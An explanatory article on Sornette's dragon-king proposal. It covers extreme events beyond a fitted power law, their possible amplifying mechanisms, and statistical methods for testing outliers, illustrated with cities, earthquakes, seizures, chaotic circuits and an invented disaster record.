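# Dragon-king outliers and tests for events beyond a fitted power law

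## Power laws and the dragon-king proposal

A dragon king is an extreme event that is too large to fit the pattern of smaller events and is produced by a different mechanism. The pattern is usually a power law, in which small events are common and large ones are rare, but enormous ones occur far more often than a bell curve would predict. The sizes of earthquakes, wars, forest fires and financial losses roughly follow power laws. Many scientists conclude that the greatest catastrophes are ordinary events that happened to grow, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will. The physicist Didier Sornette introduced the term dragon king to dispute this, arguing that in some systems the worst events form a separate class and may be preceded by warning signs. The dispute matters for estimating the risk of a catastrophe larger than any on record.

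### The power-law tail

Power laws seldom describe a whole set of data. An analyst therefore chooses a threshold u, sets aside every event below it, and fits the law to the rest. Above u, the chance that an event exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail, in which very large events are less rare. (Some papers quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is larger by one.) When size grows tenfold, the odds fall to about a third of what they were if α is 0.5, to a tenth if α is 1, and to a hundredth if α is 2. The differences compound quickly:

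| α | Chance of exceeding 10u | 100u | 1,000u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Estimates of α from real data cover this range and more. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, collected fits with α of about 0.4 for the intensity of wars, two-thirds for the energy of earthquakes, 1.5 for the revenue of Hollywood films and 3 for daily moves in the Dow Jones index. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average of the events so far tends to keep climbing as the record grows, because the largest event dominates the total. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, point out that an unlimited power law for earthquakes would eventually require ruptures too long to fit in the Earth, so the true distribution must fall off faster than a power law beyond some size.

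Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size reduces the share of events exceeding that size by the same factor, whether from u to 10u or from 10u to 100u, and no size in between is typical. On a graph with logarithmic axes, with event size on the horizontal axis and the share of events exceeding that size on the vertical axis, the power law is a straight line of slope −α. A candidate dragon king is a point, or a small cluster of points, well to the right of the line.

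### Logarithms, p-values and power

Taking logarithms of the data themselves makes the law simpler still. The log excess of an event is y = ln(x/u), the natural logarithm of its size divided by the threshold. An event has a log excess above y exactly when its size is above u·e^y, so

P(Y > y) = (e^y)^(−α) = e^(−αy)

The log excess of an event is the natural logarithm of its size divided by the threshold. An event ten times the threshold has a log excess of 2.3, and one a thousand times the threshold has 6.9. Under a power law with tail exponent α, log excesses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the same kind of distribution that describes the wait for a radioactive atom to decay.

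Tests for dragon kings rely on taking logs, which turns a power-law tail into an exponential distribution. *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) and *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) both do this because α then only sets the scale. Dividing the largest log excess by the sum of all the log excesses cancels α, so a tester can work out how the ratio behaves under a pure power law without knowing α.

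The null hypothesis of each test is that all events above u, including the suspiciously large ones, come from one power law. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value of 0.03 means that a pure power law would produce such a result in 3 out of 100 data sets on average, not that the power law has a 3 percent chance of being true. Pisarenko and Sornette treat any p-value below 0.10 as a sign of a dragon king, a lenient threshold that gives a false alarm in one of every ten data sets that follow a pure power law.

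A test's power is the chance that it detects a real outlier. Power depends on the number of events and how far out the outlier lies. A test with a power of 0.3 misses seven real outliers in ten, so a negative result is weak evidence that none exists.

### From king to dragon king

The dragon-king idea began with the size of Paris. Insee, the French statistical office, groups towns into one urban unit when no gap between their buildings exceeds 200 metres. In Insee's *La France et ses territoires* (2021), the Paris unit has 10.8 million inhabitants, and none of the other 2,466 units reaches two million. An older Insee count put Paris at 10.3 million, followed by Marseille and Lyon with a little over 1.5 million each.

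Jean Laherrere, a French petroleum engineer, named this the "king" effect in 1996, by analogy with a new king who kills off the barons and ends up richer than any commoner could be. Two years later, in *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy*, Laherrere and Sornette ranked the French agglomerations of more than 100,000 people and found that all followed a smooth line except Paris, which was far above it. China and India stood out in the same way among countries.

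That line was a stretched exponential, in which the chance of exceeding x is exp(−(x/x₀)^c) with c below one. Laherrere and Sornette proposed it as an alternative to the power law, arguing that many claimed power laws would not hold up under closer examination because logarithmic axes compress the data and hide a bend. The first king was therefore an outlier from a distribution whose far tail is thinner than that of any power law, which makes any given giant look more exceptional. Sornette responded in 2009 that a stretched exponential with c as small as the French value, 0.18, is close to a power law, here with α near 1.

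Around the time of the Paris work, Sornette and Anders Johansen reported outliers among financial drawdowns, which are runs of falling prices measured from peak to trough. The 2009 paper grouped these with examples from city sizes, fracturing materials, turbulence, epileptic seizures and earthquakes, and expanded the term "king" to "dragon-king". "King" refers to royal fortunes, which lie beyond the law that describes everyone else's wealth, and "dragon" to a different kind of animal. Sornette wanted new words partly because statisticians tend to discard outliers as errors, and he thought these events were the most revealing in the record. Paris was again his opening example, and he attributed its growth to centuries of centralized French government.

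In 2012 a physics journal devoted a special volume to the proposal. Sornette and Ouillon's introduction is more cautious than the 2009 paper. They regard laboratory fracture as a clear case, but they find no irrefutable evidence for earthquakes and leave the question open for floods. For landslides, wildfires and volcanic eruptions, they report no excess of very large events. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, still describes market crashes as dragon kings caused by herding and borrowed money.

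### Two claims in one name

Calling an event a dragon-king means claiming that it is too large for the power law that fits the other events, and that a mechanism absent from the smaller events produced it. Statistical tests of event sizes provide evidence only about the first claim.

Pisarenko and Sornette fitted a power law with α of 1.332 to the French agglomerations above 173,000 people, leaving out Paris. Under that law, the largest of 37 agglomerations would typically have about 173,000 × 37^(1/1.332) people, or 2.6 million. Paris had 10.1 million in 2006. But the same law gives a roughly 15 percent chance that at least one of the 37 would be that big, and only one of the two tests that Pisarenko and Sornette ran flags Paris as an outlier. Centralized government may explain the size of Paris whether or not it is an outlier, but the evidence for that has to come from French history.

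The simplest reason an event can look too large without a special cause is chance. Under a pure power law, the gap in log excess between the largest and second-largest events follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, however many events there are. The chance that the largest is at least ten times the second is therefore 10^(−α), or 32 percent when α is 0.5, 22 percent for earthquake energies and 10 percent when α is 1. The geophysicists Main and Naylor, whose work Sornette and Ouillon review, warn against mistaking such a gap for a dragon king.

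Combining records that cover different lengths of time can also create a false outlier. Sornette and Ouillon discuss a Colorado River dataset in which researchers had added a flood from 1884, and another from more than a thousand years ago, to a 42-year gauge record. The size of the largest of n events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). The largest flood in a thousand years will therefore be much larger than the largest in a few decades, even if every flood has the same cause.

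Hurricanes are the reverse case, with a distinct mechanism but no excess above the extended power law. They draw energy from warm seas and can last for weeks, while ordinary storm clusters soon fall apart. But the atmosphere can hold only so much water, so the rainfall distribution falls off faster than a power law at the top end. Sornette and Ouillon still accept hurricanes as dragon kings because of their mechanism. That seems too loose, because if an event without any excess can qualify, no evidence about sizes could count against the proposal. It is safer to keep the name for events that have both a distinct mechanism and an excess in size.

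Even a real outlier with its own cause may not fit Sornette's idea of a dragon king. Wheatley and Sornette examined falls within the trading day in stock-index futures from 2005 to 2011. In five European indices, the largest outliers came on 7 July 2005, the day of the London bombings. In the American indices, they came on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". The bombings were an external shock, whereas the flash crash, a price collapse driven by the market's own dynamics, looks like the internal amplification Sornette has in mind. The literature is inconsistent on this point, since Pisarenko and Sornette allow strong external forces as one possible origin of a dragon king.

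### What turns on the difference

The view that Sornette opposes owes much to the theory of self-organized criticality, which the physicist Per Bak and colleagues proposed in 1987. According to the theory, some systems under slow, steady loading drift by themselves into a state where the next small disturbance can set off a cascade of any size. The usual example is a sandpile onto which grains drop one at a time. The same toppling of grain onto grain produces slides of a few grains and slides across the whole pile. On this view, a great earthquake starts the same way as a small one but keeps going. Sornette links the position to Nassim Taleb's "black swan", which in this debate means an extreme event that belongs to the same heavy-tailed distribution as the smaller ones. Sornette and Ouillon call the view dangerous as well as pessimistic, since nobody can be responsible for a pure surprise.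 That may be a fair complaint about the view's effects, but it has no bearing on whether the view is correct.

If every event comes from one power law, the risk of events larger than any on record can be estimated by extending the fitted line. Suppose that ten events a year exceed u and that α is 1. The line then gives one event above 1,000u per century. If one event in 200 also sets off a runaway process that carries it past 1,000u, such runaways occur every 20 years on average, and the true rate of events above 1,000u is about six times what the line gives. The ordinary events would not reveal the error, and a 20-year record has a better than one-in-three chance of containing no runaway. Wheatley and Sornette add that the theorems of extreme value theory, the standard mathematics for extrapolating tails, do not apply when the largest events form a separate group.

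An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and treat a very large event as a dragon king when the ordinary process produced it by chance. Fitting the power law without that event usually gives a larger α, so the fit understates the chance that the same process will produce another event as large.

The dragon-king proposal also matters for warning. If a separate process has to build up before a large event, someone might detect it, whereas large events that differ from small ones only in how far they ran look the same at the start. Sornette lists general symptoms of a system near a tipping point, including slower recovery from shocks, parts that move more closely together, and growing fluctuations. The most convincing example is the failure of composite materials. The final break releases many times the energy of any earlier crack, and Sornette reports that the European aerospace industry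 routinely uses the sounds of cracking under load to judge whether composite structures are reliable.

Even a distinct mechanism does not guarantee a warning. Sornette and Ouillon concede that if the size of the system alone controls its dragon kings, they may occur at random times, so that one could estimate their long-run rate but not predict any particular one. Conversely, some forecasting is possible when all events share a mechanism. Earthquakes cluster in time, and aftershock models use recent tremors to update the odds for the days ahead, even though all event sizes in those models follow the same law.

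## Name the mechanism that could amplify an event

Anyone who suspects a dragon king should write down the mechanism that might have produced it before looking at the tail. Almost every great catastrophe has an unusual history if someone looks for one, partly because historians study great catastrophes more closely than small ones. Centralized government explains the size of Paris, but if Lyon had outgrown every other French city, its silk trade and its place on the Rhône would have explained that too. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, point out that researchers can always fit a model to a past event, so a correct prediction supports a theory better than a correct explanation does. Sornette and Ouillon note that searching for dragon kings may itself bias the tests.

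A mechanism is specific enough to test if it includes what feeds the growth, what stops it and roughly how large the resulting events should be. Ideally it also leaves some trace other than the size of the event. For example, Ancey's work on extreme snow avalanches, which Sornette and Ouillon review, describes how a large avalanche can fill the hollows in its path and flatten the forest that would have slowed it, so its size helps it travel further. A surveyor can look for the flattened forest without knowing where the avalanche falls on a plot of avalanche sizes.

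### Cascades

The simplest amplifier is a cascade, in which each event can set off others. The size of a cascade is the total number of events in it. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied cascades in the 1870s to find out why prominent families died out. Scientists at Los Alamos later used the same mathematics for neutrons, and in the 1970s Michio Otsuka used it for earthquakes that spread from one patch of a fault to the next. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) sets out the theory, in which the key quantity is m, the average number of events that each event directly sets off.

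Suppose that each event has two chances to trigger another, and that each chance succeeds with probability p, so that m = 2p. In a cascade of s events, every event except the first had a trigger, so s − 1 chances succeeded and the remaining s + 1 failed. Any one such cascade therefore has probability p^(s−1) × (1 − p)^(s+1). When s is large, the number of different family trees with s members is close to 4^s / (√π × s^(3/2)). Multiplying the two gives

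P(size = s) ≈ C × [4p(1 − p)]^s / s^(3/2)

where C does not depend on s.

When m is exactly one, p is a half and the bracket equals one, so only the power of s remains. The exponent 3/2 applies to the probability of one exact size. Adding up the probabilities of all sizes above s gives the chance of exceeding s, which falls as s^(−1/2), so α is 1/2. About 1 percent of these cascades pass 10,000 events, and about 0.1 percent pass a million.

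When m is below one, so is the bracket, and raising it to the power s eventually cuts off the tail. Small cascades still roughly follow the power law, but large ones almost never occur.

When m is above one, the cascades that die out have the same kind of cutoff, but some cascades never die out. Let x be the chance that a cascade does. If the first event has k follow-ons, the cascades from all k must die out, which happens with probability x^k, so x equals the average of x^k over the possible values of k. Suppose that the number of follow-ons has a Poisson distribution, the usual one when there are many independent chances and each is very small. The equation then becomes

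x = e^(−m(1 − x))

For m = 1.2, the solution below one is 0.686, so 31 percent of cascades take off.

Suppose a disease spreads in a well-mixed population of one million, where any two people are equally likely to meet and each early case infects 1.2 others on average. About 31 percent of outbreaks take off. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease in such an outbreak. Over the whole outbreak, an average person has 1.2z infectious contacts and escapes only by having none, which has probability e^(−1.2z). The share that escapes is also 1 − z, so 1 − z = e^(−1.2z). This is the earlier equation with z in place of 1 − x, so z is also about 31 percent. An outbreak that takes off therefore infects about 314,000 people, usually to within a percent or two. Outbreaks that don't take off average fewer than six cases, and fewer than one in a million of them reach 500.

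The same calculation for other values of m, again with Poisson follow-ons, gives:

| Average follow-ons m | Cutoff size for cascades that die out | Chance of taking off, and share of the population then reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 1.1 | 210 | 18% |
| 1.2 | 57 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 11 | 58% |

This model produces a pure power law only when m equals exactly one. The theory of self-organized criticality accounts for this value with a feedback that pushes m back toward one, as when slides flatten a sandpile that has grown too steep.

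The giant outbreaks spread through the same contacts between people as the small ones, so it is debatable whether they have a mechanism of their own. They seem to have one at the level of the outbreak, because their growth reinforces itself until they run short of people to infect, a stage that failed outbreaks never reach. This mechanism gives no warning on the first day, when an outbreak that will infect 314,000 people looks exactly like one that will infect five. But once ten people are newly infected at the same time, the chance that the outbreak still dies out is 0.686^10, or about 2 percent.

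In real outbreaks, m differs between diseases, places and seasons, so giant outbreaks vary widely in size. A pandemic such as the influenza of 1918 might not stand apart from smaller ones on a graph, even if it took off in this way.

### Rupture and runaway growth

A material under steady load cracks in many small steps before it breaks, and instruments can record the sound of each step. The energies of these small cracks follow a power law. Each crack also shifts load onto the material around it, which makes further cracks more likely. According to Sornette and Ouillon, the largest cracks grow larger as failure approaches. Eventually one grows too large for the surrounding material to stop, and it breaks the whole sample, releasing an outsized amount of energy.

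In a computer model by Amitrano, which Sornette and Ouillon also review, simulated rock with low internal friction deformed gradually. Higher friction made the rock brittle and produced exceptionally large ruptures beyond the power law. This mechanism is useful for testing because an engineer can measure friction before anything breaks.

Laboratory tests make the theory look stronger in one respect. Experimenters choose loads that will break the sample, so a test normally ends with an event as large as the sample itself. A network of faults or an economy may never have an event that spans the whole system.

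Damage that breeds more damage can accelerate toward a definite moment. In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity grows in proportion to its size, dx/dt = rx, and always takes the same time to double. If the growth rate r itself rises in proportion to size, then dx/dt = kx², and the solution is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

which becomes infinite at time 1/(kx₀). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight years, the next three take four, two and one, and all the doublings there could ever be fit into 16 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the date is the latest time by which the growth must change character, because the sample breaks or something runs out.

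Sornette reports excellent fits of a related curve with added oscillations to the sound energy from carbon-composite rocket tanks under rising load. Forecasting from a short record is harder because, over the first doubling, the diverging curve and an exponential curve with the same endpoints never differ by more than about 6 percent, so noisy data cannot separate them. Forecasts of market crashes and some arguments about self-improving AI rely on the same kind of curve.

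How an event grew can also be evidence of a separate mechanism. Golosovsky and Solomon counted citations to 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s, in a study that Sornette and Ouillon summarize. Between about 400 and 1,500 citations, the counts followed a power law with α of about 2.15, and a small set of papers lay well beyond it. Ordinary papers gained citations largely at random, while those few gained them steadily, with strong correlation from one period to the next. This difference in growth makes a separate mechanism much more believable than the excess citations alone would.

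### Oscillators that fall into step

Many systems consist of parts, such as faults or neurons, that build up stress slowly, release it suddenly on reaching a threshold, and then start again. Physicists call these parts threshold oscillators. A release in one part pushes its neighbours toward their own thresholds, and the strength of that push is called the coupling.

Sornette places these systems on a diagram with coupling strength on one axis and the diversity of the parts on the other. When coupling is weak or the parts are very diverse, releases spread in cascades whose sizes follow a power law. When coupling is strong and the parts are alike, the parts synchronize, and much of the system discharges at once at fairly regular intervals. Smaller events still follow the power law, but the system-wide ones form a bump beyond it. Sachs and colleagues, whose work Sornette and Ouillon review,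 simulated blocks connected by springs sliding over a rough surface. With stiffer springs, the entire system slipped far more often than expected from the power law for smaller slips.

The best evidence for the diagram comes from epilepsy, because a drug can change the coupling between neurons. In *Epileptic Seizures*, Osorio, Frei and colleagues (2007) compared 16,032 seizures, recorded directly from the brains of 60 patients, with earthquakes in Southern California. The energies of both followed a power law with α of about two-thirds. They predicted from the diagram that stronger coupling would add seizures of a characteristic size and rhythm, and tested this by giving 19 rats the highest dose of a convulsant drug that the animals could survive. The distribution of seizure energies developed a "shoulder", a surplus at large sizes, and the intervals between seizures peaked at around 13 seconds.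 In nine rats on a lower dose, Sornette reports, the energies followed a power law.

This comes close to an ideal procedure. The prediction came first, the experimenters controlled the supposed cause, and the effect appeared in both the timing and the size of seizures. But Osorio and colleagues give no p-value for the shoulder they point to on a graph. They also defined seizures differently in humans and rats, so the comparison between the two groups of rats is more informative than the one between rats and patients. The drug changed only the coupling, so the experiment did not test the diversity axis.

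Other work on nervous tissue agrees with the diagram. *Are Epileptic Seizures Quakes of the Brain?* (2011) reports a similar shoulder in the distribution of electrical pulses within a single rat seizure. Sornette and Ouillon describe Plenz's experiments on neuronal avalanches, which are bursts of firing that spread through a network of neurons. Slightly reducing excitation turned the avalanches' power law into an exponential distribution, and slightly reducing inhibition produced a second hump of very large avalanches. A branching cascade changes in the same way when m moves just below or just above one. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on the Earth's crust, because nobody can control the coupling between faults.

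### The chaotic circuits

The clearest demonstration that a dragon king can be predicted, and even prevented, used a pair of electronic circuits. In *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system*, Cavalcante, Oriá and colleagues (2013) built two nearly identical circuits whose voltages vary chaotically, meaning that tiny differences between two runs grow rapidly. One circuit drove the other, so the second normally copied the first. Occasionally there was a burst, in which the two briefly drifted apart and then came back together. A burst's size is the greatest distance it produces between the states of the two circuits.

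The team recorded nearly a million bursts. Those with sizes between 0.04 and 1.8 roughly followed a power law with α of about 1. Beyond 2.4 the distribution had a large peak, and the team identified the bursts in it as dragon kings. They occur because the circuits occasionally pass close to an unstable state in which every voltage and current is zero. Near that state, any slight mismatch between the circuits grows exponentially. The closer they come and the longer they stay, the larger the burst that follows.

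Cavalcante and colleagues forecast bursts by watching the driving circuit and raising an alarm when its distance from the unstable state fell below 0.50, on a scale where the maximum is about 4. They chose this threshold by trial to minimize false predictions. During an alarm, they applied an extra correction to the second circuit, equal to about 3 percent of the system's size. The correction was active only 1.5 percent of the time, yet it eliminated the largest bursts and left the small and medium ones unchanged. The suppression is impressive, but the accuracy of the forecasts is harder to judge because they give no counts of missed bursts or false alarms.

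It is less clear whether the large bursts were dragon kings. The peak contained about as many bursts as the power law would have put beyond that size if extended without limit. Cavalcante and colleagues suggest that the circuit has a maximum burst size, and that bursts that would otherwise have formed a long tail piled up just below it. If so, the line fitted to the smaller bursts gives about the right rate of very large ones. In their derivation, the power-law bursts also arise from the same unstable state as the giant ones. The two circuits leave that state on the same side in the smaller bursts and on opposite sides in the giant ones. A lower alarm threshold picks out larger bursts, which suggests that the approach to the unstable state carries some information about ordinary bursts too. The forecasts worked because the team knew the mechanism, and they might have worked almost as well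 without any peak.

The team also had advantages that are rare outside a laboratory. They knew the circuits' equations, and earlier research had identified the unstable state responsible for the largest bursts. They could measure the circuits continuously and record as many bursts as they liked. Cavalcante and colleagues leave open whether the corresponding unstable states are easy to find in other systems, and they doubt that one method will work everywhere. Even with the equations, they had to set the alarm at 0.32 in their simulation to match the real circuits, where they set it at 0.50.

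Similar systems can also behave differently. *Tunable power law in the desynchronization events of coupled chaotic electronic circuits* (de Oliveira, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2013) describes another pair of coupled circuits that also drifted apart in bursts, but the burst sizes followed a truncated power law and the paper reports no separate peak. As the coupling strengthened, α rose from about 1.7 to 4.7. *Extreme events in two-coupled chaotic oscillators* (2024) notes that researchers understand the origins of extreme events much better in single chaotic systems than in coupled ones.

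When the equations are unknown, a computer may be able to learn the dynamics from data. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) applies a type of neural network to several simulated systems, including a model of the circuits that Cavalcante's team built. Researchers can simulate as many extreme events as they need to train the network, but the historical record of wars or pandemics contains a handful at most, and they can't generate more.

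In *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory*, Sornette (2026) makes the general claim of predictability cautiously, calling dragon kings "in principle, more diagnosable" than black swans. He proposes to detect when a system has become fragile rather than predict the date of a crisis. This version is plausible, but a distinct mechanism helps a forecaster only if it builds up slowly enough to notice and seldom builds up without a disaster following. The circuits seem to meet both conditions, but an outbreak on its first day meets neither.

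### Ordinary reasons for a bent tail

A tail can depart from a straight line without any amplifier. Every real system has a maximum size, which usually bends the tail downward. With m exactly one in a population of a million, for example, cascades start to run short of people at around 10,000 cases. But a maximum can also create a bump when events that would have grown further all stop at about the same size, as seems to have happened in the circuits. A cluster of events near the largest size the system allows is therefore weak evidence of a separate mechanism.

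A mixture of ordinary sources can bend a tail upward. Suppose that 99 percent of the accidents above u come from an industry with α of 2, and 1 percent from an industry with α of 0.5. An accident from this mixture has a 1.3 percent chance of exceeding 10u. A power law through that point gives a 0.017 percent chance of exceeding 100u, but the true figure is 0.11 percent, more than six times as high. About nine in ten of the accidents above 100u come from the second industry, whose small accidents follow the same law as its large ones. Fitting each industry separately would make the apparent outliers disappear.

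Pooling can also hide a real dragon king. Few avalanches run down any one path, so Ancey argues that statisticians have to combine the records of a whole mountain range. Sornette and Ouillon note that the combined sizes may then follow a pure power law even if single paths have outliers. The written mechanism should therefore specify the set of events it is supposed to act on, such as those of one avalanche path, one industry or one disease.

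## Choose the events, the measure of size and the threshold

After writing down a mechanism, the analyst still has to decide what counts as one event, how to measure its size and where the power law begins. Each of these decisions can create or remove an outlier, so the analyst should make them before looking closely at the largest events, which are being tested as possible outliers.

### What counts as one event

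Sornette treats a run of daily losses in a stock market as a single event, a drawdown, because one day's losses make investors sell the next day. In his example, the Nasdaq index falls by 10 percent in a single day about once in 1,000 trading days, or once every four years. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would have odds of one in a billion and would happen about once in four million years. Yet many markets have fallen that far in recent decades. Sornette counts the three days as one drawdown of 27 percent.

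The one-in-a-billion figure is evidence against independence, but not for a dragon king. If a 10 percent fall had a one-in-five chance of being followed by another the next day, three-day runs would start about once a century without any separate mechanism. To call the crash an outlier, an analyst has to compare it with other drawdowns. Choosing the wrong unit can also hide an outlier. Sornette saw none among the daily moves of the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2000 but reports several among drawdowns.

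Merging days into one event requires a rule for when the event ends. Wheatley and Sornette recorded prices every 30 seconds and ended a drawdown when the price had rebounded from its low by more than one standard deviation of the previous day's price changes. A rule that tolerated no rebound would split a crash in two at any tiny uptick, while too much tolerance would merge separate falls. For other kinds of data, early users of threshold methods kept only the largest observation in each cluster (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*).

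The choice of spatial boundaries can also change the result. When Pisarenko and Sornette counted British cities by their administrative limits, London had 7.6 million people and both of their tests flagged it as an outlier. Neither test flagged it when they counted agglomerations, which include connected suburbs, although London then had 8.3 million people. London's population differed little between the two counts, but the estimated α for the other places fell from 1.5 to 1.0, which made a place of London's size less surprising. The effect was the opposite for Paris, where neither test flagged the city proper, with its 2.2 million people, but one flagged the agglomeration.

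Earthquakes raise the same difficulty. Some seismologists who count only the earthquakes in a narrow strip around one large fault find a surplus of great ones. Sornette reports that, according to critics, the surplus disappears when they stop dividing the data by fault. A narrow strip can contain a great earthquake but leave out many of the small ones that belong to the same region.

### How to measure size

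Deaths are the obvious measure of a disaster's size, but they can be counted directly or relative to the world's population, which has grown greatly. A war that killed one million people when the world held 250 million killed 0.4 percent of humanity, equivalent to 32 million people out of eight billion. Rescaling deaths in this way moves old wars up the ranking and can make a suspected modern outlier look ordinary. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, analyses wars using both raw and rescaled deaths.

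The mechanism that produces the events should determine the measure of size. A pandemic that ends when too few people are left to infect will kill more people in a larger population, so the share of the population killed is a sensible measure. A collapsing dam kills the people in the valley below, however many live elsewhere, so the number of deaths is better.

Rescaling also changes the size above which a record is complete. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) includes conflicts with more than 3,000 casualties, without adjusting for population. When the world had 250 million people, 3,000 casualties were equivalent to 96,000 today. After rescaling, such a record would contain recent wars with between 3,000 and 96,000 casualties but no ancient wars in that range, so u would have to be at least 96,000.

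Taleb also applies a logarithmic transformation, because no war can kill more people than exist. It replaces y deaths with approximately −H × ln(1 − y/H), where H is the world's population. A war that kills 3 percent of humanity then counts as 3.05 percent, and one that kills everybody counts as infinitely large. The transformation barely changes the size of most wars on record, so it matters more for extrapolating the tail than for testing suspected outliers.

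Some changes of measure don't affect a test's result. If the cost of an accident grew as the square of the radiation released, every log excess would double and α would halve, but any test based on ratios of log excesses would give the same p-value. Real measures are seldom so closely related. Wheatley and Sornette list Three Mile Island as a suspected outlier when they measure nuclear accidents by radiation, but not when they measure them by property damage. Analysts should also check whether a scale is already logarithmic, as earthquake magnitude is, before taking logs.

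### Records that miss small events

Historians are more likely to record large events than small ones, and this bias is usually stronger for older events. Suppose 20 events a year exceed u and α is 1. A record is complete for the last 50 years, but for the 450 years before that it contains only events above 1,000u. The recent period supplies about 1,000 events, one of them above 1,000u, and the earlier period supplies nine more of that size. A line fitted to the smaller events gives about one event above 1,000u, but the record contains ten. The old floods in the Colorado River data create a similar false surplus.

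Epidemic records miss many small outbreaks from the early twentieth century. An analyst can either raise the threshold u until the record is complete for the whole period or drop the years before it became complete.

### Estimating α without the suspect

Because log excesses average 1/α under a power law, the natural estimate of α is the number of events above u divided by the sum of their log excesses:

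α = n / (sum of the log excesses)

This is Hill's estimator. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend it over fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. For simulated data with a true α of 1.5, the histogram method gave 0.5 or less. Their formula adds 1 because they estimate the exponent of the density. The standard error is about α/√n, and they advise caution with fewer than about 50 events.

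In an invented record where u is 1,000 deaths, ten disasters exceeded the threshold, killing 1,105; 1,235; 1,400; 1,615; 1,908; 2,330; 2,992; 4,175; 6,883 and 403,400 people. The log excesses of the first nine are almost exactly the averages that a power law with α = 1 gives for the nine smallest of ten events. The same law would typically put the tenth near 18,700 deaths, so the disaster that killed 403,400 is the suspected outlier.

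The log excesses of all ten add up to 13.07, so the estimator gives α = 10/13.07, or about 0.765. With that α, a disaster above u has a 1 percent chance of killing at least 403,400 people. With α = 1, the chance is 0.25 percent. Including the suspect in the fit therefore moves the fitted line toward it, which makes a disaster of its size look four times as likely when the test compares it with that line.

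Deleting the suspected outlier causes the opposite error. The other nine log excesses add up to 7.07, so the estimated exponent is 9/7.07 = 1.27, which makes the fitted tail too thin. The nine smallest of ten disasters are a biased sample, because the selection removes the largest whatever its size.

The solution is to leave out the sizes of the top r events but to count each of them as at least as large as the next one down:

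α = (n − r) / (sum of the other log excesses + r × the largest remaining log excess)

For the invented record, r is 1 and the largest remaining log excess is 1.93, so α = 9/(7.07 + 1.93), or 1.0.

The formula follows from asking which α makes the data most probable. Each event that stays in the fit contributes αe^(−αy), the exponential density at its log excess y. Each event left out contributes only the chance of being at least as large as the largest that stays, e^(−αm), where m is that event's log excess. Multiplying these together gives

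α^(n−r) × e^(−α(sum of the other log excesses + r × m))

and the formula gives the α at which this product is greatest. Engineers use the same method when they end a test of light bulbs before all of them have failed. They do not know how long the surviving bulbs would have lasted, but they know that each lasted at least as long as the test.

Pisarenko and Sornette use this approach in one of their tests. Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2018) show in *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* that its inverse, an estimate of 1/α, is unbiased under a pure power law and close to the most precise possible without the top r events. The main reason to leave a suspect out is that including a real outlier would distort the whole fit, while leaving out an ordinary event loses only a little precision. Here, that loss is the difference between fitting ten events and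 fitting nine.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also plot the estimate of α against the number of events left out. The plot should be roughly flat for a pure power law, but outliers produce a kink. In the invented record, the estimate is 0.765 with nothing left out and 1.0 with one, two or three events left out, which suggests a single outlier.

### Where the power law begins

To choose u, an analyst can estimate α at many thresholds, plot the estimates against u and look for a range where they stay roughly constant. Wheatley and Sornette take the smallest u above which the estimates are stable, because a lower u keeps more events in the sample.

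Suppose that the invented record also lists five smaller disasters, which killed 300, 450, 600, 750 and 900 people. Leaving out the suspect's size as before gives these estimates:

| Threshold u | Other disasters above u | Estimated α | Expected number as deadly as the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 14 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.025 |
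| 2,000 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.022 |

The estimates settle near 1 for thresholds of u = 1,000 and above. At u = 100, the fitted law predicts almost one disaster as deadly as the suspected outlier in a record of this length, so that event is no longer an outlier.

Lowering the threshold u from 1,000 to 100 deaths makes the outlier disappear because the record has fewer small disasters than the power law implies. With α = 1 and ten disasters above 1,000 deaths, there should be about 90 between 100 and 1,000, but there are only five. The lower threshold adds 2.3 to the log excess of every large disaster, and five small ones are too few to bring the average back down. The higher average lowers the estimate of α, which makes the fitted tail too heavy. On logarithmic axes, the data curve is shallow on the left and steeper on the right, and a straight line fitted to all the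 data passes above the suspected outlier.

Wheatley and Sornette found that a line fitted to the 35 largest Indonesian cities is so shallow that Jakarta falls below it. Jakarta's p-value was under 0.10 only when they tested it against fewer than ten other cities.

Setting u too high wastes data. Only nine ordinary disasters exceed 1,000 deaths, which gives a 90 percent confidence interval for α of 0.52 to 1.6, and only two exceed 3,000. Setting u too low is usually worse. Clauset and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets whose power law began at 100, and the average estimate of α worsened quickly when they set the threshold below 100 but slowly when they set it above.

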